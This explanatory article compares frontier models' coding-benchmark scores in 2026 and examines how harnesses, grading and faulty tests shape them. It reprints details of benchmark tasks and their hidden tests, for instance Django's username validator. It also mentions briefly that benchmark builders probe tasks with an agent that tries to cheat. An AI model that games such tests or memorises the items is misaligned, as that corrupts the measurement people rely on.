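# How much frontier language models differ in software development, and how they are compared

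## What does it mean to say that one model is better at software development?

Large language models are programs trained on text, including a lot of source code, and they can write and edit both prose and software. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell them for programming, and usually release a new model with a table of test scores comparing it with its rivals. Claims that one model is better at software development than another are mostly based on tables like these.

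A *model* is a trained network that only produces text on its own, so a second program, the *harness* (many sources call it a scaffold), gives it instructions, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and stops the work at some point. A model working inside a harness is a *coding agent*. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of *tasks*, such as fixing a bug in an existing project, with a fixed way of grading them. *Hidden tests*, which are automatic checks that the agent never sees, determine whether its code works. The *pass rate* is the share of tasks on which the code passes, so it measures the model and harness together.

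In 2021 the usual test was HumanEval, whose self-contained problems need only a few lines of code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took its tasks from real projects instead, and the best model tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. Claude 2 had no harness in today's sense. A text search selected some files, and the model wrote its change in one attempt. When given exactly the files that the human fix had changed, it solved 4.8%. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a screened subset of 500 tasks, of which GPT-4o solved 33.2%. By February 2026 the best score on this subset was 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark because of faulty tests and leaked solutions (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). These scores are not a guide to the models of late 2026.

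### One task, from bug report to verdict

SWE-bench Verified is still a good example of how a model's work is graded, because its tasks, tests and grading program are public. One task, `django__django-11099`, began as a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, a ticket on Django's bug tracker, Grosse reported that Django would accept a username ending in an invisible line break. Django compared each username with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which should allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. The closing `$` stands for the end of the text, but in Python it also matches just before a final line break. Grosse suggested stricter markers, `\A` at the start and `\Z` at the end, in both places where Django used the pattern.

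The agent gets this report and a copy of Django as it stood before the repair, but not the human repair or the tests used for grading. What it can do next depends on the harness, the program around the model. SWE-bench's public leaderboard accepts systems of any design, but its maintainers also run every model in one deliberately plain harness, mini-SWE-agent, so that only the model varies. In that harness the agent's only tool is a command line, which it can use to search, open and edit files, run Django's existing tests, or write a small script that reproduces the bug. EvalScope's *SWE-bench Verified mini agentic*, another group's version of this set-up, allows 250 steps by default and 60 seconds for each command. A competent agent would find the file with the two patterns, change them, try a name with a line break at the end and submit.

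The agent submits a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and lines to add. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, the grading program applies the patch to the project inside a container (a sealed software environment that is the same on every machine) and runs two groups of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass after the human repair, so they check whether the bug is gone. The "pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the human repair, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. The agent solves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

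Debian's *test_validators.py*, a later copy of Django's own test file, shows roughly what the check requires. Both username validators must reject "trailingnewline" followed by a line break and still accept ordinary names such as "joe" or "jean-marc". The human fix changed only `$` to `\Z`. Grosse's fuller version behaves the same way, so it should also pass. An agent that fixed only one validator would fail and get no partial credit.

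Jimenez and colleagues gathered such tasks automatically. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that had been merged, resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks, some of them close to impossible. In one, from the library scikit-learn, the hidden test required a warning in the exact wording the developers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not read. OpenAI therefore had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers examined each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault in its description or tests. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI then made a set of 500 from the remainder, including as many of the longer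 tasks as it could and choosing the rest at random.

### Five hundred verdicts, one number

The score is the number of solved tasks divided by the number of tasks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in public results retrieved in July 2026, the two leading entries had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, or 79.2%. Each task is worth 0.2 percentage points. A task counts as unsolved if the answer is wrong, the patch does not apply, or the run times out.

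Every task counts equally in this average, however hard it is. The developers who screened the tasks also estimated how long each would take an experienced engineer. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the developers put 39% of the tasks under fifteen minutes and another 52% between fifteen minutes and an hour. They expected only 45 tasks to take longer, so an agent that failed all 45 could still score 91%. The estimates may be too low. METR, an evaluation organisation, had engineers attempt four of the "under fifteen minutes" tasks, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Nearly half the tasks come from a single project, Django.

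Two entries can get the same score by solving different tasks. The two that each solved 396 tasks had 378 of them in common, and each solved 18 that the other did not.

### What else enters the score

Two testers can run the same model on the same benchmark and publish different scores. The harness is one of several reasons. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many such tests, reports that the harness can change SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

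- The prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of that model in September 2026, has a footnote about a benchmark called FrontierCode. OpenAI gave Astra an additional message there, asking for "clean, mergeable code". The footnote applies to none of the other models in the table.
- Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before and between its actions. The scores in the same announcement are the highest at any effort, which need not be the setting a customer would pay for.
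- The budget. A cap on steps, minutes or tokens (the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes) turns unfinished work into a failure.
- The tasks that the tester actually ran. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by the author of OpenAI's withdrawal post, compares the companies' habits. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 Verified tasks. Anthropic ran 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. Epoch AI uses 484, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The choice matters at the top of the table: 380 solved tasks are 79.7% of 477 but 76.0% of 500.
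- The number of attempts. Companies have averaged their Verified scores over anything from 4 to 25 runs, which steadies a score without raising it. Counting a task as solved when any one of several attempts succeeds does raise it. On SRE-Bench, where the model must work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four.
- The grader. SWE-bench relies on tests, but some benchmarks use a second language model as judge, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of judge can shift the score considerably.
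- The machine. A brief spike in memory use can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded, and engineers at Anthropic ran one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, under six different resource limits to see how much this matters.

### The kinds of work

Even a perfectly standardised score would cover only the kinds of work in the benchmark. In SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the tasks involve fixing a reported bug. The bug report describes what goes wrong and sometimes, as with Django's usernames, how to fix it.

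Requests for new features make up another 9%. These require someone to decide how the software should behave, and a hidden test can fairly check only the decisions stated in the description. ProgramBench, which the SWE-bench team released in May 2026, tests whether models can write whole programs from scratch. Terminal-Bench is the best-known test of terminal work, in which the agent operates a computer through typed commands. The grader may inspect the final state of the machine as well as any code the agent has written. Other benchmarks cover narrower specialities. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) describes GSO, in which the agent must make a program run faster and reach at least 95% of the speed of an expert's version.

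A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a project that takes many hours can exceed that limit, while a fifteen-minute repair does not. When the limit is reached, the harness typically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary, which OpenAI acknowledges can leave out why an earlier fix failed. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses MirrorCode, a benchmark of long coding tasks that Epoch AI built with METR.

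Another measure is whether a maintainer, the person responsible for a project, would accept the code, which requires more than passing the tests. OpenAI's message to Astra on FrontierCode reads like a list of common complaints: needless test files, unrelated clean-up, new helper functions where suitable ones exist, and disregard for the project's conventions. A patch can have all these faults and still solve a SWE-bench task.

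A model may be better at one of these kinds of work and worse at another. Similarly, Ge and colleagues note that within a single benchmark, agents can fail on different tasks for different reasons, which the overall pass rate doesn't show.

### What "substantial" can mean

People who ask whether models differ substantially may want to know any of three things.

One question is whether the difference between two models' scores could be due to chance. An agent can solve a task today and fail it tomorrow, and a test of 500 tasks is only a sample of those that could have been set. A gap of two or three tasks may therefore disappear when the test is run again. The strength of the evidence for a difference depends only partly on its size. A tester with enough tasks can establish a very small difference, while one with few tasks may miss a sizeable one.

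Comparisons usually express how much better one model is in percentage points, but the same gain removes a larger share of failures when the starting score is higher. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of an agent's failures, while going from 80% to 90% removes half. Another measure is task length. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. Agents with horizons of two and eight hours suit different jobs, even if both solve nearly every short repair.

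The last is whether the difference would change what a user chooses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) lists what a developer picking an agent for daily work cares about: the cost of each solved task, the time it takes, and how much supervision the agent needs. A model's score gives none of these. When two models score the same, price alone can decide the choice. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on an index of coding agents, at lower cost. Conversely, a wide gap on day-long projects matters little to someone who only needs small repairs.

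### The competing views

Liu and colleagues argue from the task-by-task results behind the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard that the leading systems have converged. The top ten entries all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so they differ only on the remaining 164. Among the top thirty, no entry differed from the one ranked next to it by more than chance could explain. When two leading systems differ in score, the stronger one solves almost every task that the weaker one does. The entries date from 2023 to 2025, and Liu and colleagues add that failing to find a difference between two agents does not prove that they are equal.

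Others hold that the leading models still differ clearly once the tasks are hard enough. They argue that scores on older tests are close together because nearly every strong model can do most of the tasks. In OpenAI's September 2026 table, the six models score between 67.4% and 74.1% on a benchmark called DeepSWE, but between 19.1% and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Gemini 3.8 Flash is second on DeepSWE and last on Terminal-Bench 4.0. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) also supports this view. It fitted a statistical model across many benchmarks and found that the gap between the best and worst language models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses.

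The third view is that the harness matters as much as the model, or more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes this as a thesis about long tasks and leading models of comparable strength. It argues that changing the harness while keeping the same model often changes the score as much as changing the model while keeping the same harness, and may change it more. The reasoning is that a harness helps some models more than others. For example, a harness that makes the agent check its own work helps a model that is often wrongly confident more than it helps a cautious one, so a ranking obtained in one harness may not hold in another.

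## What do current tests ask, and how far apart do the leading models score?

SWE-bench Verified no longer separates the best models. In November 2026, *APEX Benchmarks*, the leaderboards of Mercor, a company that builds tests of professional work, listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 98.2% on it and the fifth-placed model at 93.5%. The debate over whether leading models differ now centers on harder tests. Most of the evidence on software comes from five of these: Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE, FrontierCode, FrontierSWE and APEX-SWE. Their tasks are very different, so the same score can mean different things on different tests.

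### What the five tests contain

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 command-line tasks. More than a hundred contributors and reviewers worked on it, according to the Terminal-Bench team. The tasks extend well beyond software development, and an agent may have to submit a code patch, a formal proof, a music score or an engineering drawing. Before accepting a task, the team tests it with a strong agent, the reference solution, and an agent that tries to cheat.

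Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reprints one task, which is to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The instructions state every requirement. Hidden checks compare the new library's answers with the original's and then time it on pairs of 300-point networks, where it must be at least 5,000 times as fast on average. The agent has eight hours and may use the internet, though not to look for solutions. Most models on the benchmark's leaderboard run in their developers' own harnesses, and each model's score is its pass rate over five attempts at each task.

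DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, is closer to ordinary programming. Its 113 tasks are set in 91 active open-source projects, and Datacurve's *DeepSWE* lists the languages as TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never sent the solutions to the projects, so a model could not have learned them from a project's history. According to the launch page, the instructions are about half as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, but the solutions need 5.5 times as much code. The hidden tests check what the program does, however the agent wrote it.

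Every model on the DeepSWE leaderboard runs in mini-SWE-agent, without internet access, and attempts every task four times. Epoch AI notes that an attempt counts as a failure if the agent runs out of time or exceeds the amount of text the model can process. Attempts that break because of a provider's outage don't count at all.

FrontierCode, made by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tests whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers built 150 tasks from projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are deliberately short, so the agent has to work out much of what the maintainer wants from the existing code and the project's guidelines.

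Each FrontierCode task has a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. Hidden tests check that the patch works. Other checks run the agent's own tests on the old, broken code (where they should fail), limit how much of the project the agent may change, or have a language model judge readability. Some criteria are "blockers", meaning a maintainer would reject a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

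In an example from Lu and colleagues, an agent working on a C++ project had to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning the program prints. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the rest straight to the error output. The program prints the same text either way. But if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` writes, only the first line would go to the new destination, so the maintainer had made this a blocker.

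Cognition runs each model five times at every reasoning effort and reports the average at the best setting. The headline score is usually the one on "Main", the 100 hardest tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* adds that the harness differs by model (Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent or Devin), and that version 1.1 gives zero to a run that consulted a source containing the solution. In October 2026 Cognition released version 2.0, which has tasks from 55% more projects, 43% more blockers, and reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code. Version 2.0 also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a bug report describes a bug in one place and a neighbouring function has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

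FrontierSWE has the longest tasks of the five. Version 2, from September 2026, has 34 tasks, and an agent may spend up to 20 hours on each. They include rewriting the version-control program Git in the programming language Zig and training a weather-forecasting model, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*. Each attempt is scored from 0 to 100%, and the headline score is the mean of five attempts per task, averaged over all tasks. All models run at maximum reasoning effort in the benchmark's own minimal harness.

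Mercor and Cognition built APEX-SWE. Software engineers hired by Mercor wrote the tasks, and Cognition reviewed a subset of them (Hiremath, Kottamasu and colleagues, 2026). Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs* describes 200 tasks of two kinds. In "integration" tasks, the agent builds and deploys a system that connects several services. In "observability" tasks, the agent traces a failure in a running system through logs and similar records, then repairs it. Unit tests check the result, and a language model grades it against an expert's rubric. Mercor has released 50 similar tasks but keeps the full set private so that nobody can train on it.

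These rules make scores hard to compare across tests. Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE report pass rates. A FrontierCode score can't exceed the pass rate on the same runs, because a patch that clears every blocker earns at most full marks and usually a little less. A FrontierSWE score can include credit for work that falls short of the goal. DeepSWE and FrontierSWE also fix the harness, while score gaps on Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode may partly come from differences between harnesses.

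### OpenAI's table of September 2026

The coding table that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra shows how much the choice of test matters. It covers two models from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one from Google. The last column, added here, gives the gap in percentage points between the highest and lowest scores.

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Spread |
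|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% | 52.6% | 44.5% | 37.3% | 19.1% | 38.8 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 67.4% | 73.7% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 73.8% | 6.7 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 50.9% | 53.4% | 53.5% | 47.5% | 43.6% | 9.9 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 64.9% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 8.6 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores equals about 26 of the 66 tasks on Terminal-Bench and fewer than eight of the 113 on DeepSWE. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, accounts for nearly half of the Terminal-Bench gap. The other five models still span 20.6 points on that test, about three times their range on DeepSWE. On DeepSWE, Gemini 3.8 Flash trails Astra by only 0.3 points, or a third of one task.

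Other models have the same profile as Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), published a week after OpenAI's table, lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 68.5% on DeepSWE and 21.5% on Terminal-Bench 4. Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 67.5% and 20.3%. Several developers had evidently matched the leaders on repairs and additions to open-source projects, but not on Terminal-Bench's longer and more varied work.

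The difference in harness could explain some of this, since DeepSWE's plain harness removes whatever advantage a company gets from its own, but it probably doesn't explain most of it. OpenAI also ran four of the models on an internal set of database migrations, where Astra scored 63.9%, Fable 5.1 57.8%, Fable 5 50.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 42.7%. The four models rank in the same order on Terminal-Bench, with about the same gap between first and last, but on DeepSWE Sol is ahead of both Fable models.

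OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date. Its table supports this on Terminal-Bench and on the migrations. On FrontierCode Main, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Astra scored within 0.2 points of each other, even with Astra's extra instruction. The table omits Fable 5.1's score on a composite index of coding agents. Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, reports in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Fable 5.1 led with 70 and Astra scored 67.

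A newer version of a model is not necessarily better on every test. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 beats Fable 5 by 11.3 points on Terminal-Bench but scores slightly lower on DeepSWE and both FrontierCode sets. A buyer who upgraded because of the Terminal-Bench result might see no improvement in routine repairs.

Mercor's separate runs agree reasonably well with OpenAI's figures. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mercor got 54.5% for Astra and 53.0% for Fable 5.1, both about three points below OpenAI's figures but in the same order. On DeepSWE, it got 73.2% for Astra, against OpenAI's 74.1%. However, a three-point difference between testers is larger than many of the gaps between models that people see in the table.

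### Did rivals catch up, or did the tests change?

The gaps had looked much wider a few months earlier. On DeepSWE's first leaderboard, in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 70%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 54% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 32%. In June, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported scores of 65.5% for Fable 5 and 45.3% for the next model. Two leading models were similarly far apart on SWE-bench Pro, at 80.3% and 58.6%, though Lu and colleagues found that its tests accept bad patches far more often than FrontierCode's do.

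DeepSWE gives the clearest evidence that rivals caught up, because its tasks and harness hardly changed. Datacurve's notes on version 1.1 of DeepSWE (2026) report that it cleaned up the grading and removed some unreliable tests, but that pass rates and the order of the models stayed close to those of version 1. By 20 June, Fable 5 scored 70% and GPT-5.5 scored 67% (DeepSWE, 2026), so an Anthropic model had closed a 16-point gap in about a month. Fable 5 cost $21.63 per task, and GPT-5.5 cost $7.23. Google's small models improved even faster. ChatAI's *DeepSWE Is a New Coding Agent Benchmark* records 28% for Gemini 3.5 Flash on the first leaderboard, and by September Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8%.

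The top score rose much less over the same period. It was 70% in May, 74.1% in OpenAI's September table, and 75.2% on Mercor's board in November, where Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 led. Meta reports 79.0% for a variant, Muse Wonder Full, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* does not class the benchmark as saturated, and the best models still fail about a quarter of their attempts. But if many of the remaining tasks have faulty tests or are too hard for every current model, scores would bunch together just below the top even if the models differed in ability. Models really have been catching up on DeepSWE's kind of task, but this may overstate how close they are in general.

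APEX-SWE tells a different story. The runner-up in June was another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the best from any other company was OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at 41.5%. By November Anthropic held all five of the top places on Mercor's board:

- Claude Opus 5.5, 67.6%
- Claude Sonnet 5.5, 66.4%
- Claude Opus 5, 63.7%
- Claude Fable 5.1, 63.6%
- Claude Fable 5, 58.9%

The 20-point gap closed mainly because Anthropic released more strong models. But Google came close on integration tasks, which make up one half of the test. Mercor lists Gemini 3.6 Flash second on them at 64.2%, behind Fable 5.1 at 68.1%.

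The same list casts doubt on the June figure. Fable 5 scored 65.5% in June and 58.9% later. Its score on observability tasks, which Mercor had called the most impressive part, fell from 69.7% to 54.2%. Mercor's margin of error on the total is about six points either way, so chance could explain the overall fall. But the 15-point drop on observability tasks, which make up half the test, suggests that the tasks, the grading or the way Mercor ran the model had changed. The 20-point lead is therefore best quoted with its date.

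Revising a test can open a gap between two models that haven't changed. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, which had 74 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% and Fable 5 scored 33.8%. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and gave every task the same eight-hour limit, because some agents had been running out of time. In OpenAI's table of 4.0 results, Fable 5 leads by seven points, with 44.5% to Sol's 37.3%. The time limit is a plausible cause, since Fable 5 had used about twice as many tokens as Sol on version 3.0 and so had more to gain from a longer run. The team also dropped two tasks because models refused to do them, which would help any model that had refused.

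FrontierCode has changed even more. Lu and colleagues reported 34.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the Main set in June. A month later, *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reported 46.5% for the same model on version 1.1. Cognition then scored eight models on versions 1.1 and 2.0. Scores ranged from 43.9% to 54.6% on 1.1 and from 17.7% to 45.5% on 2.0, so the spread grew from 10.7 points to 27.8. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 1.3 points on 1.1 and by 2.7 on 2.0, while its lead over Grok 4.7 grew from 7.0 points to 16.9. The harder version mainly widened the gap between the top two models and the next group.

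None of these models changed between the two versions, so the size of a gap depends on the choice of tasks. Tasks that both models solve, or that neither solves, narrow the gap in their average scores. Benchmark makers know this and choose tasks accordingly. The Terminal-Bench team wanted a harder version because scores on the old one had bunched together, and the team now removes any task that every recent model solves five times out of five. Benchmark makers who keep doing this will keep finding gaps, even if the models are no further apart on everyday work.

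Between May and November, rivals caught up on the tasks from early 2026, and newer tests revealed work on which they still trail.

### The leaders in November 2026

Two tables from November give newer results. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares that model with four others, and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) includes more models. Cognition used Terminal-Bench 4.1. Under the benchmark's numbering rules, version 4.1 has the same tasks as 4.0 but different grading.

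| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.1 (Cognition) | FrontierCode 2.0 (Cognition) | FrontierCode 2.0 (Anthropic) | FrontierSWE v2 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 49.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% | 47.3% | 45.5% | 62.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 32.4% | 56.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 61.5% | 43.8% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 42.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 65.2% | 46.2% | – | – |
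| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 41.1% | 61.2% |
| Muse Wonder | 47.0% | 25.3% | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 38.8% | 28.9% | – | – |

Anthropic's Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol lead both of Cognition's tests in this table, scoring within five points of one another on each. Meta and xAI are at least 18 points behind on both. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because Sol is its efficient model for everyday work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends GPT-6.2 Astra, which neither table includes, for the hardest projects.

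The models rank differently on other kinds of work. On ProgramBench, the test of writing whole programs, Cognition also reports scores of 66.0% for Sol, 65.0% for Opus 5.5 and 45.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. SWE-Atlas QA consists of questions about how an existing body of code works. Opus 5.5 came first on it, Grok 4.7 and Muse Wonder tied for second with 73.4%, and Sol had the lowest score of the eight models in the table, 61.3%. So a team that mostly needs help understanding existing code would have reason to consider Grok, despite its poor results at changing code.

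Fable 5.2 leads by 4.4 points on FrontierSWE, which tests models on day-long projects. Astra scores higher than Opus 5.5 there but lower on FrontierCode. FrontierSWE has so few tasks that passing instead of failing one of them on all five attempts raises a model's total by almost three points.

Versions of one company's models can differ more than models from different companies. Fable 5.2 scored 16.7 points more than Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 2.0. Google sells several models under the name Gemini 4, and their scores on that benchmark also vary. In October, Cognition reported 26.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Anthropic reported 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and Cognition reported 46.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. A score for "Claude" or "Gemini 4" is therefore hard to interpret without the model's full name and the month.

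Fable 5.1 also fell further behind Astra when FrontierCode changed, from 2.4 points on version 1.1 to 10.4 on version 2.0. One possible reason is that version 2.0 added security repairs, and Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with safeguards that send many cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Customers use the model with the same safeguards, so the score may describe the product fairly even if it understates the model's own ability.

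Scores from different tables aren't always comparable. Opus 5.5 has similar scores on FrontierCode 2.0 in Anthropic's table (45.5%) and Cognition's (47.3%), but on ProgramBench Cognition reports 65.0% and Mercor reports 20.0%. Cognition and Mercor must be running the test or counting results differently, so a reader who compared one model's Cognition score with another's Mercor score could find a 45-point gap between two equal models.

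### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model or train it further. The best-known open-weight models for programming are Chinese: Moonshot AI's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM and the models from DeepSeek. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of their leading models.

In the spring and early summer of 2026, open models were far behind on every new test. On DeepSWE's first leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 70%, Kimi K2.6 24% and DeepSeek-v4-pro 8%. On the first version of FrontierCode Main, Kimi K2.6 was the best open model with 16%, less than half Claude Opus 4.8's score. GLM 5.2 solved 5.1% of Terminal-Bench 3.0, while the best models solved about 34%. However, GLM 5.2 ran in Claude Code, a harness that Anthropic builds for its own models.

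Older tests showed a much smaller gap between leading models. In July, Pan and colleagues reported Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores of 81.0% for GLM-5.2 and 86.9% for Opus 4.8, a gap of about six points. The same two models were 22 points apart on FrontierCode 1.1 Main.

By November the gap had closed on some of the older tests. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash led Mercor's board for SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of SWE-bench in nine programming languages, with 98.2%, and was within a point of the leader on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It still trailed Claude Fable 5 by 13 points on the original SWE-bench Verified tasks, but on roughly 50 new tasks that Mercor wrote in the same style, it scored 82.7% and Fable 5 scored 78.7%. Fifty tasks are too few to show that DeepSeek's model is better, but the result suggests that much of Fable 5's lead depended on the old tasks. The gap on DeepSWE has nearly closed as well,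 with Mercor reporting 72.9% for Kimi K3 and 73.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

On the hardest tests, the gap now depends on the kind of work. In September, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was 36 points behind OpenAI's Astra on Terminal-Bench 4. In Cognition's November table, its successor, Kimi K3.1, scored 59.7% on version 4.1, six points behind Opus 5.5 and slightly above Astra's September score. On FrontierCode 2.0, Kimi improved only slightly, from 17.7% for K3 in October to 19.9% for K3.1 in November, when Opus 5.5 scored 47.3%. K3.1 also scored about half as much as Opus 5.5 on ProgramBench. Cognition adds that Western open models are further behind than Chinese ones.

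An open model can therefore complete long technical tasks nearly as well as the leading models and still write patches that a maintainer would reject. Further training can improve patch quality. Cognition trained Kimi K3 further to produce SWE-2.1, which scored 41.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, more than twice Kimi K3's score and six points behind Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, SWE-2.1 scored 50.0%, nearly ten points less than Kimi K3.1. Cognition designed FrontierCode and trains its own models toward the same idea of good engineering, so SWE-2.1's advantage on that benchmark may not carry over fully to other measures of code quality.

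## Are the tests sound enough to rank models?

A hidden test can fail code that meets the task's requirements, or pass code that doesn't. Both errors change scores, but they change the order of models only if they affect some models more than others. Suppose two models each write correct code for 80% of tasks. If the tests reject a quarter of each model's correct patches, both score 60% and the comparison is still fair. If the tests reject 20% of one model's correct patches and 30% of the other's, the scores are 64% and 56%. The models are equally able, but their scores differ by eight points, which is more than the spread of all six models on DeepSWE in OpenAI's September table.

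Most of the evidence about such errors concerns SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are public and which many agents have attempted.

### Faults in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 after auditing 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. It chose the tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82.

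In 49 of them, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. One task was to make Pylint's diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a working solution with a differently named function fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the description hadn't mentioned. For example, a change to SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three bugs together. The task described only one of them but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

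The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose hard tasks, where faults are likely to be most common. The 82 faulty tasks mean that at least 16.4% of the 500 are faulty. Epoch AI, in its notes on SWE-bench Verified, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%.

In a later study, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the description and tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They counted a task as too strict only if both models concluded that some reasonable, correct fix would fail. On tasks that people had already sorted, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Across the full benchmark, it flagged 23% of tasks. One flagged task is to stop a Django date field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the field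 to return exactly "0-0-0", which the bug report never mentions.

These faults do not seem to affect every model equally, because scores have kept rising. A model that passed every sound task and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%, but Mercor listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 98.2% in November, or about 491 tasks. If Mercor ran the full set with its original tests, Opus 5.5 must have passed at least 73 of the faulty tasks, which OpenAI had described as extremely difficult or impossible for even the best model or human.

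### SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, had designed it to be harder and clearer. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 actively maintained projects, written in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. People wrote a specification for each task, with a problem statement, a list of requirements, and the names that new code must use, so an agent should have less to guess than on SWE-bench Verified.

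By July, OpenAI had withdrawn the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a two-stage audit. An automated filter first used the instructions, the tests and some models' attempts to flag 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one review, agents with access to each project ran tests and studied the failures, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's summary figure is about 30%. The other 445 tasks got no detailed review, so both counts leave out any broken tasks that the filter missed.

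OpenAI sorted the faults into four main kinds:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Direct effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details that the task left open | Lower, because correct code fails |
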